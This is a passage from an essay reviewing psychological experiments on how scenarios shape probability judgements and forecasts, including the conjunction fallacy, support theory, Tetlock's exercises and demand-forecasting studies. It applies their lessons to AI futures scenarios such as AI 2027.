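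Others who have studied the practice also emphasise this close involvement. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, write that Shell's later scenarios, though perhaps less brilliant, had a deeper impact because senior leaders took more ownership of them. They add that the practice became established only after the company added training and redesigned its planning system. *Four decades of business scenarios*, by a veteran futurist, finds that scenarios influenced corporate decisions where the team that wrote them stayed together to act on them.

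Even with a facilitator, people can settle on the story they like. Kleiner ran a scenario project for an internet company at the height of the dot-com boom. It produced three stories of easy success and one, "Gruel", in which investors stopped funding internet businesses. He could not interest his clients in Gruel. The funding did stop, and the company did not survive.

Someone who downloads *AI 2027* or a government report has none of this support. Nobody finds out what they already expect, explains what each story would mean for their work, or objects when they settle on one. The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises are closer to Shell's practice, because participants make decisions inside a scenario, but far fewer people have taken part in them than have read *AI 2027*.

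Some scenarios from the Shell tradition did reach people who had no part in writing them. In 1991 and 1992, 22 South African politicians, business leaders, trade unionists, academics and activists met at Mont Fleur, near Cape Town, with help from Adam Kahane, a former member of Shell's team. They wrote four stories about the end of apartheid, three of them warnings and one hopeful, and newspapers printed a 16-page summary. Shell's book claims that the stories changed how people thought and acted. The most specific testimony it cites is from Trevor Manuel, later the finance minister, who said in 2000 that he could still recite all four with his eyes closed. Manuel was present when the group wrote them, so his memory is evidence about the effect of taking part, not of reading the newspaper summary.

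## Experiments on how likely people judge scenarios to be

Shell's planners learned how managers read scenarios by watching them in meetings. Psychologists have studied one part of this in controlled experiments, where they describe a future event to people and ask how probable it is. They often give two groups different descriptions and compare the answers.

### Adding detail to one story

In July 1982, 115 participants at an international congress on forecasting in Istanbul estimated the probability of events in 1983. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked one group how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations completely. The other group judged a very short story in which the Soviet Union invades Poland and the two countries completely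 suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together.

Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a combination of events to be more probable than one of its parts, even though it can't be. Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern with other events, among both forecasters and 245 Canadian students. The averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.

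| Who judged | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause added |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | US–Soviet suspension of relations: 0.14% | Soviet invasion of Poland and suspension: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | 30 percent fall in American oil consumption: 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices and the same fall: 0.36% |
| Students | North American flood that drowns more than 1,000 people: 2.2% | Californian earthquake that causes such a flood: 3.1% |

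Tversky and Kahneman thought the added cause misled people because it is easier to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened than how likely both are together. A diplomatic break seems quite likely after an invasion of Poland, and that higher probability raises people's estimate for the whole story.

Tversky and Kahneman tested the role of the causal link with a question about a man chosen at random from a health survey. Of 115 students, 58 percent wrongly said he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. Another 90 students got a version in which the heart attack and the age referred to two unrelated men. The error rate fell to 29 percent, although heart attacks and being over 55 were just as common as before.

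Adding a cause to a scenario raises its judged likelihood most when readers would not have thought of the cause themselves. The oil question produced a smaller difference than the Poland question, perhaps because anyone who imagines a large fall in oil consumption already has high prices in mind. In another problem, students ranked how likely various findings were in a police investigation of a convicted smuggler. Only 23 percent thought it more likely that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. The figure rose to 50 percent when the statement added that he had killed the employee to stop him talking to the police. Scenario writers look for steps like this that are plausible but not obvious, such as the leaked memo that leads to the committee's vote in *AI 2027*.

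Added detail that explains nothing can also raise an estimate if it fits what people already believe about those involved. An essay on the website Read the Sequences describes a 1981 experiment in which 68 percent of subjects thought Ronald Reagan, then president, was more likely to support unwed mothers and cut aid to local governments than to support unwed mothers. Cutting aid would not cause him to support unwed mothers, but it sounds like something Reagan would do, and the essay suggests that people average the plausibility of the two claims. Averaging can't be the full explanation, though, because when Tversky and Kahneman asked 96 students about a runner, 48 percent ranked a combination of two results as more likely than either result alone. An average would fall between the two.

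The forecasters in Istanbul have a partial defence, because none of them saw both versions of the Poland question and so none contradicted themselves. The story reminded one group of a route to a diplomatic break that the other group may have overlooked, and people who learn of a new route should raise their estimates. If that is what happened, the other group's estimate of 0.14 percent was too low. This defence doesn't work for the heart-attack question, where each student compared the two statements directly, but it may well apply to many readers of scenarios. The experiment can't show whether the story corrected an estimate that was too low or produced one that was too high, because nobody knows the right probability.

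### Imagining an outcome

A story can change people's estimates even when it tells them nothing new. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked undergraduates to imagine the result of the 1976 American presidential election before it took place. The first of his two experiments had 97 participants. According to OpenJDM's *The Availability Heuristic*, they imagined a win for either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter, and imagining an event was enough to make people judge it more likely. Voters already knew that either candidate could win, so the defence of the Istanbul forecasters is much weaker here.

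In earlier experiments, people who explained how a hypothetical event might happen then judged it more likely, and psychologists attributed this to the causal connections people made while explaining. Carroll proposed that ease of imagining could be enough to raise estimates. People often judge how likely an event is by how easily it comes to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic, and picturing an event makes it come to mind more easily. Other researchers also found that people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them.

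If ease of imagining drives the effect, scenarios bias judgements towards outcomes that are easy to tell as a sequence of events. Tversky and Kahneman warned that people overrate an outcome reached through a series of likely steps, such as a plan's success, compared with an equally probable one that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. An AI takeover can be told as a series of steps, whereas a disappointing decade for AI might result from any of many minor obstacles that wouldn't make much of a story.

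Participants in these experiments read a sentence or two, or imagined a familiar event. A long scenario gives readers much more to picture but also more chances to find a step they don't believe, so the effects may be larger or smaller for a document like *AI 2027*.

### Splitting an outcome into several stories

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler developed a theory of what happens when one description becomes several. According to their *Support Theory* (1994), people can give different probabilities to the same event when it has different descriptions. Each description has some amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence for it that a person has in mind. If s(H) is the support for a hypothesis and s(A) the support for its alternative, then:

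judged probability of H = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

Tversky and Koehler use "unpacking" to mean replacing a general description with a list of its parts. Unpacking usually raises the total support, which produces subadditivity. The list may remind people of possibilities they had forgotten, or make them take familiar ones more seriously.

The theory can explain the earlier AI accident example, in which someone's estimates rose from 10 to 20 percent in total. Suppose this person's support is 1 for "a serious accident happens" and 9 for "no serious accident happens", which gives 10 percent. A report then names a hospital, a power grid and "somewhere else" as possible locations, and the person's support for these is 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8. That adds up to 2 instead of 1, although the three locations cover the same accidents as before.

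- If one question lists all three places, the answer is 2 / (2 + 9), or about 18 percent.
- If three separate questions each name one place, the alternative each time is a vague "not there". With support of 9.4 for "not in a hospital", the hospital gets 0.6 / 10, or 6 percent. The power grid gets the same. With support of 9.2 for its alternative, "somewhere else" gets 8 percent. The total is 20 percent.
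- If the report instead describes several ways to avoid an accident, and so raises the support for "no accident" from 9 to 14, the chance of an accident falls to 1 / 15, or about 7 percent.

A writer can move the estimate from 10 percent to 7 or 20 without offering new evidence, by choosing which outcome to describe in several versions.

The theory also predicts that when there are only two alternatives, the probabilities people give them will add up to 100 percent. Both probabilities are calculated from the same two amounts of support, so someone who gives an accident 10 percent will give "no accident" 90 percent. A reader who treats the two endings of a branching scenario as the only alternatives will therefore give them probabilities that sum to 100 percent. These answers will look coherent even if the future will probably match neither ending.

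Unpacking a hypothesis can substantially change even experts' probability judgments. In *Auditor Probability Judgments* (2003), experienced decision-makers from large international accounting firms received information about a client and judged how likely various events were. Unpacking one hypothesis into four formally equivalent ones more than doubled its judged likelihood.

The same effect appeared in an experiment with 32 men who had experience planning searches for missing people. Some began by considering five scenarios for how a fictional lost person could have left the search area, and others began with scenarios in which the person was still inside it. The first group gave a higher probability that the person was outside the area. In a real search, such a shift could change where the team looks. Most participants also gave the individual scenarios a higher total probability than the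 broader outcomes that included them.

Unpacking does not always raise estimates. When researchers divided a category into typical examples, its judged probability did not change, and when they used untypical examples, it fell. *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment* (Carlson and Yates, 1989) reported a related mistake. People very often judged "A or B" to be less likely than one of the two alone, apparently because they averaged the two probabilities. A writer who adds a far-fetched route to an AI takeover may therefore make takeover seem less likely overall, although another route can only add to its probability.

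### Tetlock's scenario exercises

Philip Tetlock tested scenario exercises on political experts and described the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Consultants were selling these exercises to businesses as a cure for overconfidence, and he wanted to know whether they helped. The experts worked through possible futures on two topics, the break-up of Canada and the Japanese economy. The economist Bryan Caplan summarised the findings on Econlib (2006).

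Before the exercise, experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to roughly 100 percent. Afterwards, they judged every outcome more likely. In the Canadian case, the average expert's probabilities added up to 158 percent. If all the estimates had risen in proportion, an outcome first put at 30 percent would have risen to about 47 percent.

Support theory can explain such a total. When experts ask what would follow if Quebec seceded, and then which other provinces might leave and whom they would join, they compare each detailed story with a vague alternative. Tetlock wrote that as the plots become vivid and plausible, "it becomes increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus".

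Tetlock divided his experts into "hedgehogs", who interpret events through one big theory, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and are more willing to change their minds. In most of his research, foxes forecast better. In the scenario exercises, however, the experts who inflated their probabilities most were foxes judging their own speciality. They presumably knew enough to make an odd story plausible and were open-minded enough to take it seriously, whereas hedgehogs dismissed it. Similarly, *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (Tetlock and Lebow, 2001) found that professional observers of world politics who were strongly committed to a theory were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly gone another way.

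The exercises also made the forecasts less accurate, because experts raised their estimates for events that did not happen. That result depends partly on how events turned out. Canada stayed together, but Quebec came very close to voting for sovereignty in 1995, and a slightly different vote would have made some of the raised estimates more accurate than the original ones. The total of 158 percent would be an error whatever had happened. Dividing every estimate by 1.58 would correct the total, but it would still leave too much probability on the stories the expert found most absorbing.

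These findings should concern anyone who writes scenario sets for well-informed, open-minded officials, because such officials resemble the experts who did worst. But Tetlock's experts explored the possibilities at length. Someone who reads five finished stories in an afternoon does less imagining and may be less affected.

### The pull towards equal shares

In *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005), Craig Fox and Robert Clemen show that when people divide probability among a list of outcomes, their answers lean towards an equal share for each one. They suggest that people typically start by giving every outcome the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. They call the resulting probabilities "partition dependent" because the starting point depends on how somebody divided up the possibilities.

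When people judge the probabilities of K listed outcomes, they start from 1/K for each. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which people's answers also depended on the list when they gave a range instead of a single number.

*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models these judgements as a mixture of what a person believes about an outcome and an equal share. In a simple version, where p is the person's own probability and w is the weight they give to equal shares:

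judged probability = (1 − w) × p + w × 1/K

To apply this formula, suppose a reader of the invented ten-step story starts with the forecaster's beliefs (6.4 percent for a treaty that holds, 4.3 percent for the catastrophe and 89.3 percent for everything else) and has a w of 0.3, a figure chosen only for illustration.

If the reader considers only the two endings, their probabilities rescale to 60 and 40 percent. The reader then gives the catastrophe a probability of 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 50, or 43 percent, which is ten times the forecaster's figure. The pull toward equal shares adds 3 percentage points. Nearly all of the increase comes from leaving out the other outcomes, which have a combined probability of 89.3 percent.

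| What the reader considers | Treaty holds | Treaty collapses, catastrophe follows | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster's beliefs | 6.4% | 4.3% | 89.3% |
| Two endings only | 57% | 43% | Not considered |
| Two endings and "neither" | 14.5% | 13.0% | 72.5% |
| Two endings and three different futures | 10.5% | 9.0% | 80.5% |
| Treaty holds, three versions of the catastrophe, and "neither" | 10.5% | 21.0% | 68.5% |

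In the fourth row, the three extra stories divide "everything else" among them. In the last row, the writer splits the catastrophe into three versions that together have the same 4.3 percent chance. Both lists contain five futures, but the reader's estimate of the catastrophe is more than twice as high in the last row.

The prediction is less alarming for a reader who remembers that both endings depend on a shared opening. This reader might give the endings 57 and 43 percent if the governments have signed the treaty, but keep the chance of reaching that point at 10.7 percent. The catastrophe would then get 4.6 percent, barely above the forecaster's figure. For a branching scenario, the pull towards equal shares is a much smaller problem than forgetting how improbable the opening is.

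For *AI 2027*, the pull toward equal probabilities would also move readers away from the authors' view that the race ending is more likely. A reader who gives each ending 50 percent is more hopeful than the authors about what follows the committee's vote. This assumes that readers treat two endings on a website like two categories in a questionnaire. That seems a fair guess, but Fox and Clemen's method asks people to assign a probability to every category, and most readers of a story never do that.

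### When another story helps

People who have only one story in mind tend to neglect the alternatives, and a general reminder that others exist does not fully correct this. In one experiment, researchers showed car mechanics a diagram of reasons a car might not start, with several common causes removed. The mechanics should have moved all the missing cases to "other problems", but they raised that category by only half the right amount. Non-mechanics did much worse. If a reader gives too little probability to unnamed futures, a specific additional story can correct this better than adding "or something else might happen".

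Adding a story is most likely to correct an estimate when its outcome differs from those of the earlier stories and the reader's probabilities must total 100 percent. Any probability the reader gives the new story must then come from the others. In the invented example, adding separate stories about the neglected futures lowers the estimated probability of catastrophe from 13 percent to 9 percent, closer to the forecaster's 4.3 percent. The correction can go too far, because readers also shift probability to very unlikely stories.

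Inflation should dominate when people judge each story separately, as Tetlock's experts seem to have done, because they can then raise one estimate without lowering another. It should also dominate when several stories lead to the same outcome. Reading five detailed accounts of an AI takeover and one of a slow, uneventful decade would tend to raise a reader's estimate of the chance of a takeover, even if their probabilities add up to 100%. The exception is a reader who knew of only one route to takeover and had badly underestimated the others. Some of that reader's increase is a correction, but we can't determine how much from experiments that measure only judged probability.

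Rewording a question can reduce some of these errors. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five percent wrongly gave the combination the higher figure. When students instead estimated how many of 100 men fitted each description, the error rate was 25 percent. It fell to 11 percent when they also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55. A scenario writer could ask readers to picture 100 futures and estimate first how many reach the branch point, then how many end in each way.

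## Experiments on forecasts made after reading scenarios

Planners want readers of a scenario set to make better forecasts or decisions than they would have made without it. Several experiments test this by having people read or write one or more scenarios and then predict a date or quantity, give a range for it, or choose where to spend money. The forecasters whom Tversky and Kahneman tested in Istanbul, by contrast, judged how probable a short story was without having to use it.

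### Writing pessimistic scenarios about one's own work

People tend to expect to finish tasks earlier than they do, apparently because they picture a single path on which nothing goes wrong. In *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000) tried to correct this by having students picture something going wrong.

In their first experiment, 81 students each chose an assignment due within three weeks and wrote a realistic, best-case or worst-case account of how they would complete it. They then predicted when they would finish if events followed the account, and said when they really expected to finish.

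| Account the student wrote | Finish if the account came true | Finish the student really expected |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 1.4 days before the deadline | 1.1 days before |
| Best case | 2.4 days before | 1.5 days before |
| Worst case | 0.7 days after | 1.4 days before |

The realistic accounts contained only one problem for every two students, which made them close to best-case accounts. The worst-case accounts contained almost six problems each, yet the students who wrote them expected to finish about as early as everyone else. On average, students finished almost exactly at the deadline. Twenty percent missed it, though none had expected to.

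Students may have ignored the worst-case scenarios because they found them far-fetched. They rated their plausibility at 4.2 out of 10, compared with 8.6 for the realistic scenarios. In the next experiment, Newby-Clark and colleagues therefore asked 109 students to describe how they would complete an assignment, without asking them to be pessimistic. The students then had to suppose that this had not happened and describe another way, and then a third.

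Students' later accounts were more pessimistic without any prompting. In the third, they finished 0.9 days before the deadline, compared with 1.9 days in the first. When students gave their real expectation, it was 1.7 days, and only the date in the first account helped to predict it. They actually finished about one day before the deadline, so many had written down a more accurate forecast and then disregarded it.

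The first story was also the most hopeful one, so either its position or its hopefulness could explain this result. Another experiment separated the two explanations by having some students write the best case first and others the worst case first. In either order, the best-case date predicted a student's real expectation and the worst-case date did not, so hopefulness mattered more than position.

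The claim that pessimistic scenarios had no effect is harder to establish. Students who wrote the worst case first expected to finish 1.2 days early, compared with 2.0 days for a group that wrote nothing. The difference was not statistically significant, but with about 33 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of that size. Newby-Clark and colleagues reply that they found effects in other experiments with similar numbers of people. However, the clearest of those effects was far larger, which made it much easier to detect.

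### Reading a scenario about someone else

That large effect came from two experiments on tax returns. Five weeks before the Canadian deadline of 30 April, 98 students wrote a scenario about completing their own return. In the optimistic version they posted the return on 2 April, and in the pessimistic version on the last day. Newby-Clark and colleagues also told each student to make the scenario either plausible or implausible.

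Students who wrote a plausible optimistic story expected to file 19 days before the deadline, while those who wrote an implausible one expected to file 12 days before it. Students who wrote pessimistic stories expected to file 14 or 16 days early, with no reliable difference between plausible and implausible stories.

Another 98 students then each read one of these stories and predicted when its writer had actually filed. They also read the writer's instructions, so they knew the writer had been told to write an optimistic or a pessimistic story. The story's tone was therefore almost no evidence about the writer. Even so, those who read an optimistic story predicted a date 21.6 days before the deadline, and those who read a pessimistic one predicted 6.4 days before. This gap of 15 days compares with a difference of only about one day between the predictions of the writers themselves for the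 two kinds of story.

The stories also misled their readers. Where the researchers knew the true filing dates, readers of optimistic stories had predicted that people would file 20 days before the deadline, but those people filed 11 days before it. Readers of pessimistic stories had predicted 6 days, and the people they were judging filed 13 days before the deadline. These errors roughly cancelled across the whole group, whose average prediction was 13 days. This might suggest giving each reader both stories, in the hope that they will average the two.

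### Giving readers the best and worst cases together

In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) gave readers both kinds of scenario. They showed 68 business students at Bilkent University charts of weekly demand for six phones and tablets over 20 weeks. For the following week, each student predicted demand for every product, stated how confident they were of being within 5 percent, and divided a factory's capacity of 750 units among the six products.

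One group saw only the charts. A second group also read a mildly optimistic and a mildly pessimistic scenario for each product, and a third read strongly worded versions. For one phone, the optimistic scenario described good reviews and a fair price, while the pessimistic one described a dispute with the supplier of a key part.

The researchers had generated the demand figures at random around an average of 125 units, with no trend, and nothing in the scenarios affected demand. The best forecast for every product was therefore 125.

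| | Charts only | Mild pair | Strong pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 23 | 23 | 22 |
| Average forecast error, in units | 16.9 | 24.3 | 23.4 |
| Average chance of meeting a product's demand in full | 44.9% | 42.2% | 42.6% |
| Expected total sales, in units | 665 | 628 | 643 |

Students with scenarios made forecasting errors about 40 percent larger than students without them. Their production decisions were also worse, with expected sales 3 to 6 percent lower. When Goodwin and colleagues replaced the students' forecasts with those of commercial software, which had an average error of 10.7 units, and adjusted the plans to use all of the capacity, the groups no longer differed significantly. Poor forecasts therefore seem to explain the poor decisions.

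People who extend a chart by eye usually give too much weight to the latest figure, and reading the scenarios increased this error. In the phone example, demand had fallen from 134 to 123 to 99 units over the last three weeks. The statistical model fitted to the students' answers implies a forecast of about 99 for a student who saw only that chart, and about 92 for one who also read the scenarios. Together, the two scenarios lowered the forecast even though one of them was optimistic.

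Goodwin and colleagues conclude that students paid attention to the scenario that matched the latest movement in the chart and discounted the other. The supplier dispute seems to explain a recent fall, and the good reviews seem to explain a recent rise. The researchers inferred this from the forecasts and did not measure which scenario each student attended to, but it fits the way the errors grew in both directions.

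The scenarios did not make students more cautious either. Their confidence implied that demand had a standard deviation of 5 or 6 units, when the true figure was 12.5 for half the products and 25 for the others. The implied figure hardly varied between the groups. *Judgmental adjustments and scenario use*, a later conference presentation (Önkal, Gönül and Goodwin, 2020), lists reduced overconfidence among the findings of this experiment, but the published figures show no such reduction.

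The students rated the scenarios above 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 for usefulness in making forecasts. Shell's managers also appreciated Wack's presentations, but most of them then failed to act on what they had heard, so readers' praise is poor evidence that a scenario set works.

The experiment put scenarios at a disadvantage because the supplier dispute was fictional and the right response was to ignore both stories. A real manager who hears about such a dispute has learned something that last month's sales do not show, and should probably lower the forecast. The result shows that a balanced pair of scenarios need not produce a balanced forecast, but not that a pair containing real information would do more harm than good.

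### How each scenario changes the other

Researchers may also ask readers of a scenario set a conditional question, such as what demand will be if a particular scenario happens. The answer shouldn't depend on which other scenarios the readers have seen, because each scenario describes a separate possible world.

*Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* (Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments on forecasts of product demand and a stock market index. Some people saw only a best-case or a worst-case scenario, and others saw both. Seeing the opposite scenario raised forecasts for the best case and lowered them for the worst, which psychologists call a contrast effect.

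Suppose people forecast sales of 150 units after reading only the best case, and 100 after reading only the worst case. People who read both might forecast 160 and 90. In this invented example, the gap between forecasts grows from 50 to 70 units even though the scenarios are the same. Goodwin and colleagues also found that people who read both scenarios were more confident in their forecast for each one.

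A contrast effect could distort how readers understand a moderate scenario. Someone who reads the British government's "Slow Burn" alongside "Take-Off" may picture much weaker AI than the text describes, and weaker than if they had read it alone. Contrast could exaggerate the race ending of *AI 2027* less, because an outcome in which almost everybody dies is already near the extreme.

The same effect may sometimes be useful. People generally give ranges that are too narrow, so a planner who uses a reader's best-case and worst-case forecasts as the ends of a range might get a more realistic range if the reader has seen both stories. Any improvement would come from one error partly offsetting another, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to be the same size.

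### Studies more favourable to several scenarios

Paul Schoemaker, whose 1993 paper is among the most cited on scenario planning, thought the method works by using the conjunction fallacy to counteract overconfidence. A vivid story about an outcome outside a manager's expected range might therefore persuade the manager to widen the range.

He tested this with business students, who chose strategic issues that mattered to them and estimated quantities such as profit margin or market share. After working with scenarios, they gave wider ranges around their best guesses. Planners hope for this result, but the experiments had no control group, so some students might have widened their ranges simply because they had spent longer on the problem. According to Newby-Clark and colleagues, the scenarios did not make forecasts more accurate.

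In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) asked 186 psychology students to forecast quantities such as Chicago's murder rate and the world's population over the next 50 years. Some students first read one or two scenarios, and a comparison group read none. Reading any scenario made students more confident, and those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one.

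Kuhn and Sniezek also asked for ranges, because a person's confidence in a forecast and the width of the range they give don't always change together. The number and type of scenarios affected the ranges, but conflicting scenarios did not lower confidence. A reader could therefore accept that the murder rate might fall anywhere in a wide range and still feel sure of a particular forecast. A scenario writer who asked readers only how confident they were would miss some of the scenarios' effects.

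*Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) provides better support for adding stories. Earlier researchers had reduced bias by telling people to consider the opposite of what they expected. In three experiments, Hirt and Markman asked people to explain how hypothetical outcomes might come about. They found that explaining any plausible alternative, not just the opposite, led people to think of further possibilities, and their judgements became less biased.

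This finding suggests that writers, who often pair a disaster with a success, might open readers' minds just as well with a different kind of disaster or a future in which little happens. But the alternative has to be plausible. A reader who finds the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* too lucky to take seriously may not benefit from it in this way. The people in these experiments also had to work out an explanation themselves, whereas a finished scenario supplies one.

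### Experts who had to choose investments

Most of these experiments used students, who had little reason to care about demand for a hypothetical phone. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014), Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues worked with American transport agencies that were choosing real projects. The agencies invited company heads, transport executives, government planners and others who knew the region or the industry, and told them their views would inform the agencies' plans for the next 30 years.

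Each of the three workshops lasted a day and used three or four scenarios. The researchers randomly assigned each expert to one scenario, while keeping the mix of occupations similar across groups. The experts read their scenario beforehand, watched a video about it, discussed it and judged which projects would be useful in that future. The groups then met, watched the videos for every scenario and compared conclusions. The experts gave their own recommendations before they read anything, after working on their assigned scenario, and at the end.

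At a state transport department considering 16 projects, experts changed their recommendation or their confidence in 55 percent of cases between the start and the end of the experiment. They called 46 percent of their judgements "highly certain" both times. At an ocean port, 69 percent of judgements changed, but average confidence rose only from 81.1 to 81.4 percent. Experts became surer about some projects and less sure about others, and these changes nearly cancelled out in the average.

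In the morning sessions, each group worked with a single scenario, and the experts' recommendations moved towards what would suit it. They were supposed to be recommending projects for the real future, about which the scenario gave no evidence. At the port, when a group had found a project useful in its scenario, 63 percent of changed judgements became more favourable to the project, compared with 47 percent overall. When a group had found a project wasteful, 69 percent of changed judgements became less favourable, compared with 53 percent overall.

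Scenarios had less influence on experts who were already certain. Experts changed 71 percent of all their judgements, but only 37 percent of those they had been certain about. Part of this difference arises because someone at the top of a confidence scale can't become more confident. But it may also mean that scenarios have the least effect on the people planners most want to reach.

The clearest sign of a benefit came from a workshop at a federal agency, where 27 experts chose how to invest in 13 kinds of infrastructure. The options ranged from building specific projects, the least flexible choice, to setting aside money for later use.

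| Option | Before the scenarios | After all the scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Least flexible | 65% | 50% |
| More flexible (third of four) | 12% | 23% |
| Most flexible | 7% | 11% |

A person who takes several futures seriously should value the freedom to change course, so this shift toward flexibility suggests that the scenarios led the experts to take more than one future seriously. The experts still chose the least flexible option half the time. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the experts may have thought American infrastructure was too run-down to wait.

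None of the workshops had a control group, since the agencies wanted every expert to take part fully. A day of discussion without scenarios might have had similar effects, and people asked the same question twice often give different answers anyway. The questionnaire also indicated how flexible each option was. The statistical test treated 351 recommendations as independent, although they came from only 27 people, so the shift towards flexibility is less certain than the reported significance suggests.

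### Why the results differ

The experiments varied several things at once, which makes their disagreements hard to interpret.

| Study | Who took part | What they did with scenarios | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newby-Clark and colleagues, own tasks | Students | Wrote one to three | No clear change in predictions after pessimistic scenarios |
| Newby-Clark and colleagues, other people's tax returns | Students | Read one | Predictions 15 days apart |
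| Goodwin and colleagues, demand errors | Business students | Read an opposing pair | Larger errors, same overconfidence |
| Goodwin and colleagues, contrast | Individuals making market forecasts | Read one or an opposing pair | More extreme and more confident forecasts with a pair |
| Schoemaker | Business students | Wrote several | Wider ranges |
| Kuhn and Sniezek | Psychology students | Read none, one or two | More confidence; ranges also affected |
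| Hirt and Markman | People explaining hypothetical outcomes | Explained one or more outcomes | Less bias after a plausible alternative |
| Phadnis and colleagues | Field experts | Read and discussed one, then three or four | Average confidence unchanged; more flexible choices |

Newby-Clark and colleagues reviewed earlier work and noticed that alternative scenarios had raised people's confidence when a researcher supplied them and lowered it when people made up their own. They suggest that people find their own stories more plausible and relevant than supplied ones. Inventing a second future also shows people how easy it is to invent one, while reading a finished account may make them feel better informed.

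The tax experiments appear to show the reverse, because the readers changed their forecasts and the writers did not. But those readers were predicting someone else's behaviour. They had no wish for the return to be early, knew less about the person, and could do nothing about the result. Newby-Clark and colleagues think this lack of a personal stake explains the difference, and that the readers would have changed their forecasts even more if they had written the scenarios themselves. To test this, researchers would need to compare four groups, with people reading or writing about either their own tasks or someone else's.

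Whether imagining an outcome changes a forecast may depend more on people's control over the outcome than on whether they want it. Carroll's participants could do little about the presidential election, and imagining a candidate winning raised their estimates even when they did not want that candidate to win. A student who imagines a computer failing the night before a deadline can plan to borrow one, and can use that plan to justify keeping the original forecast.

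The studies also differ in their choice of scenarios. A best case and a worst case lie on one scale, so readers can easily match either to a rising or falling chart and contrast the two. The transport scenarios came from a grid like the one described earlier, and each would need different things from roads, ports and railways. Experts could look for projects that were useful in most of the scenarios, which gave them a reason to keep several futures in mind. No experiment here gave one group an opposing pair and another a varied set for the same task, so the advantage of variety remains a reasonable guess. Practitioners' rules about how many scenarios to write haven't been tested this way either.

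How scenarios are divided among readers may also matter. In a follow-up to the demand experiment, Önkal and colleagues gave 118 people a single scenario for each product, either optimistic or pessimistic and either mildly or strongly worded. Both the outlook and the strength of the wording affected individual forecasts. Strength had made no significant difference in the earlier experiment, where each person read both an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario. The researchers then formed 59 teams of two, each with one person who had read the optimistic scenario and one who had read the pessimistic one, and asked them to agree on a forecast. The effect of one scenario's wording depended on how strongly the other was worded. Giving each scenario its own advocate prevents a team from dropping one without discussion, though the forecast they agree on may still be inaccurate.

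The experts at the transport agencies got better results, but they also had a full day, a facilitator, a varied set of scenarios and a real decision, whereas the demand forecasters had two paragraphs and a chart. Nobody gave the same task to both kinds of people, so the difference can't be attributed to expertise alone. Newby-Clark and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to groups, or to organisations with an elaborate procedure such as Shell's.

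Finally, the studies measure success differently. Wider ranges are good if people's ranges were too narrow, which they usually are, but a wide range can still have the wrong centre. Lower confidence is an improvement only for people who were overconfident. Nobody knows whether the port's experts were overconfident, because the value of their projects won't be known for 30 years. Accuracy is the strictest measure, and scenarios do worst on it. In the work Newby-Clark and colleagues reviewed, generating alternatives made people's forecasts more accurate in one study and less accurate in another, and two further studies of scenarios found no effect.

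### What carries over to AI scenarios

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people different AI scenarios and then compared their forecasts. The nearest substitute is evidence about phones and tax returns, and some of it applies to AI scenarios better than the rest.

The experiments on task times apply most closely to AI developers. A company that plans to finish its safety tests before releasing a model is predicting when it will complete its own work. It has a deadline, some control over the timing, and a strong preference for one answer. Its staff might write a convincing account of how the tests could overrun and still not change their forecast. In that case, the experiments would support checking how long earlier tests took and asking people outside the project for a forecast, though outsiders may be too easily swayed by any account the staff show them.

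Most people who read *AI 2027* or a government report are closer to the students who read about someone else's tax return. They did not write the story and have little control over what happens. They may shift their forecasts a long way towards a scenario even when they know it was chosen for a purpose, such as showing how things could go well. The comparison is imperfect because people have a stake in whether AI kills them or takes their job, and may already have strong opinions. The experts who were already certain about a project shifted their forecasts less than their colleagues did.

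The demand experiment suggests that readers of a balanced set of AI scenarios will favour whichever story fits the latest news, such as rapid progress after an impressive new model or a plateau after a disappointing one. But demand in the experiment had no trend, so any reaction to the latest figure was a mistake. AI abilities have been rising, and a new result can be real evidence about the speed of progress. Readers may still overreact to it, but nobody can measure by how much without knowing the right forecast.

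The sizes of these effects are even less likely to transfer to long AI scenarios. A reader spends minutes on a paragraph about a phone, but perhaps hours on a scenario with charts, footnotes and two endings. The longer text can be more persuasive, but it also gives a sceptic more to object to. The subject is also less familiar, because students know roughly how long an essay takes, while nobody has seen superintelligence arrive.

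A direct test would not be difficult to run. Researchers could randomly assign people to read the race ending of *AI 2027*, the slowdown ending, both endings, a varied set of scenarios such as the British government's, or nothing about AI. Everyone would then give a range of dates for superintelligence and the probability of several outcomes, including "none of these", and answer again a month later. Comparing people who read both endings with those who read one would show whether a second ending changes only what people expect after the committee's vote, or also how sure they are that the vote will happen.

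## How readers took AI 2027

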